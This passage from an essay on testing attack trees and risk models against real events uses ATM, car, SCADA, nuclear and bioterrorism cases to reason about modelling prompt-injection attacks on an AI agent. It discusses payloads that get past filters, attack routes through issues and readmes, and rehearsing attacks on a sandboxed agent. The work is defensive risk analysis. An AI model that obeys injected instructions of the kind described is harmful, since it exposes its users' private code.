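Models of crime have an advantage over models of rare attacks because banks and police collect figures on crime. In *Using attack-defense trees to analyze threats and countermeasures in an ATM*, Fraile, Ford and colleagues modeled a cash machine in a gas station. A team of four spent six days on the tree, and the owner of the case study also spent ten days preparing documents, collecting data and outlining the scenario. One branch, in which criminals connect their own device to the machine's computer, contains 900 different attacks.

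They calculated the probability of card skimming, in which criminals copy customers' cards with a hidden reader. The domain expert gave installing the reader a probability of 0.85 and copying the card a probability of 1. The defenses were chip technology, with an estimated probability of 0.2 of stopping the attack, and contactless cards, with 0.6. Together these stop it with probability $1-0.8\times0.4=0.68$, so the result is

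$$0.85\times1\times(1-0.68)=0.272.$$

Historical data and industry surveys suggested about 0.3. Fraile and colleagues conclude that the model and the data are consistent.

They knew the target in advance, so the match is not a successful prediction. They compare the calculated value with past data and, if the gap is large, change the tree or the leaf values and try again. A model adjusted this way will match that data whether or not its leaves are right. For instance, swapping the values for the two defenses gives 0.272 again. With the original values, removing contactless cards would raise the probability to 0.68, and removing chip technology would raise it to 0.34. With the swapped values, these results are reversed. Both versions fit the past data equally well, but they rank the two defenses in opposite order of importance.

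A better test would have adjusted the tree to the 2015 crime reports and then compared it with later reports. The case study still shows that the exercise can expose errors in a tree's logic. An early version joined physical and logical attacks with an AND, which implied that criminals would use explosives and malware on the same machine at the same time. The team noticed the error when they listed the attacks, and corrected it. They also found that figures for whole categories of crime were often easier to get than figures for single steps. For an injection tree, neither kind of figure is available for real losses, since Nakibly and Babo's 43 attacks on GitHub are a count of attempts.

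Fraile and colleagues also mention an experiment by DARPA, the US military's research agency, that comes closer to testing whether attack trees lead to better defenses. A team of hired attackers studied a system, drew an attack tree and carried out their plan without detection. The agency then used the tree to change its defenses. The tree was certain to cover the attacks, because the people who drew it also chose them. To test whether the changes helped, another team would have had to attack the changed system.

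### Trees drawn before the attack

The best historical evidence would come from attack trees drawn before the attacks they are tested against, because analysts couldn't have adjusted them to fit. One candidate is *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks based on dark-side scenarios* (Ruddle, Ward and colleagues, 2009), which contains 15 attack trees for EVITA, a European project whose partners included BMW, Bosch and Continental. It predates the Jeep attack, which became public in 2015, by more than five years.

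One of the trees is for an attack on the head unit, and another has unauthorized braking as its goal. Ruddle and colleagues also foresaw the type of attacker. One motive they list is a hacker's wish to gain a reputation by breaking into a car and publishing the results, and they note that an attacker may prefer to control a car remotely because physical access is riskier. But none of the 15 trees has steering as its goal, and nine concern traffic control, warning messages, emergency calls or tolls. The project was about cars that communicate with each other and with the road, so its analysts concentrated on those services.

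This suggests good coverage of goals and entry points, but the comparison isn't fair, because someone who knows the Jeep attack can easily pick out the two trees that resemble it. A fair scorer would have to decide in advance what counts as a match, then check whether the trees connect the head unit to the brakes by the route the attackers took. Ruddle and colleagues also analyzed a general design, not a particular car. They rated attacks on a five-point scale by the effort required, so they gave no frequencies to compare with real events, and a single later attack couldn't test their ranking.

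Industrial control systems offer an even weaker comparison. *The Use of Attack Trees in Assessing Vulnerabilities in SCADA Systems* (Byres, Franz and Miller, 2004) applied attack trees to a communication protocol for industrial equipment. Stuxnet, malicious software that targeted such equipment, appeared six years later and, according to Ivanc and Klobučar, spread through local networks and removable drives. An infected drive can bypass a protocol completely. If the trees left out that route, it would show that the analysts had chosen a narrow subject, not that they had analyzed it badly.

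These two cases therefore leave the question open. To make a later comparison fair, an analyst would have to publish a complete, dated tree, say which systems it covers, and fix the scoring rules before anyone knows the attack.

### Reactors and shared causes

Nuclear engineers have a much longer record of comparing such models with real events. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen Report. It used fault trees to estimate how often safety systems fail, and event trees to combine those failures into accidents. An event tree starts with an initial event, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each later event, and every branch has a probability.

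The study estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The world's power reactors have since run for close to 20,000 reactor-years, so the estimate implies about one meltdown. There have been five: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011.

The estimate looks too low, but the evidence is less clear than it first appears. The study examined two American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design. The three meltdowns at Fukushima had a single cause, a tsunami, so they count as one accident here. If the expected number of accidents over this period were one, three or more would still happen by chance about 8% of the time. Half a century of operation is too short to test whether such a small probability is accurate.

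WASH-1400 did better at covering the kinds of failure that later occurred. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. The study had included small leaks and human error, and it had rated small leaks as a greater danger than the large pipe breaks that regulators concentrated on.

The Fukushima nuclear plant had grid power and backup generators. Multiplying their separate failure probabilities would give a very small chance of losing both, but the same earthquake cut off the grid and caused the tsunami that flooded most of the generators. Similarly, a single injection payload can get past two filters or compromise two agents that run on the same model.

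The behavior of the parts is the main thing that doesn't carry over. Engineers have failure records for thousands of pumps and valves, and a pump or valve doesn't respond to a new defense the way an attacker does.

### An opponent who chooses

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) applied the reactor method to terrorism, using event trees to rank 28 biological agents, such as anthrax, by the expected number of deaths from an attack. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) strongly criticized the result for mathematical and statistical mistakes, for models far more detailed than the data could support, and, more fundamentally, for how it represented terrorists.

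The book's third chapter, the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, describes the model as a tree with 17 stages, from how often terrorists try to attack, through their choice of target and biological agent, to whether anyone detects the release. Each agent had up to 350 million paths in theory. Experts had to supply a range of probabilities for thousands of branches, and software drew 500 sets of values from these ranges for each agent.

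DHS then scaled the results so that the risks of all the agents added up to one, but didn't publish the number it had divided by, so the output showed only how the agents' risks compared. The committee pointed out that this made the results useless for risk management decisions, since a defender can't weigh a relative score against the price of a vaccine. It also made calibration impossible to check, even if there had been enough attacks to compare with. DHS (2008) answered a draft of the criticism with its own technical review.

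The model wrongly treated each of the terrorists' decisions as a random event. It assigned a probability to their choice of target, as one might to a valve sticking. A terrorist who learns that a country has stockpiled a vaccine for one biological agent may choose another.

The same mistake would mislead the software company. Earlier, one attempt succeeded with probability 0.008 through an issue and 0.0016 through a readme. Suppose an analyst assumes that attackers choose issues 80% of the time and readmes 20% of the time, which gives an average success probability of 0.0067. If the company blocks the issue route and the analyst leaves these shares unchanged, the estimate falls to 0.00032, a reduction of 95%. For an attacker who always chooses the better route, the probability would fall from 0.008 to 0.0016, a reduction of only 80%, which leaves five times the risk the analyst expects.

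An attack tree can avoid treating the opponent's choice as a random event, because an OR node can take the most successful branch instead of an average. But an analyst can repeat the mistake inside a leaf, for example by giving the compliance leaf the contest average of 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 even though attackers can rehearse and send only a payload that worked.

Injection has some features of both a reactor accident and a terrorist attack:

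| | Reactors | Bioterrorism | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data on single steps | Failure records for pumps and valves | Mostly expert estimates | Many tests of compliance, little on setup and retrieval |
| Opponent who responds to defenses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Realistic rehearsal of the whole event | Very expensive | Out of the question | Cheap |

The most useful difference is that attacks on an agent can be rehearsed at little expense. A company can copy its agent into a sandbox with fake private code and let attackers try it thousands of times, whereas nobody can check a reactor's fault tree by causing a hundred meltdowns. The company could therefore repeat the Swedish exercise. The analyst would write down the tree, the ranking and the probabilities in advance. Attackers who had not seen them would then have two days to make the code public. To test the advice as well, the company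 could give a second group of attackers a copy of the agent with the recommended defense in place.
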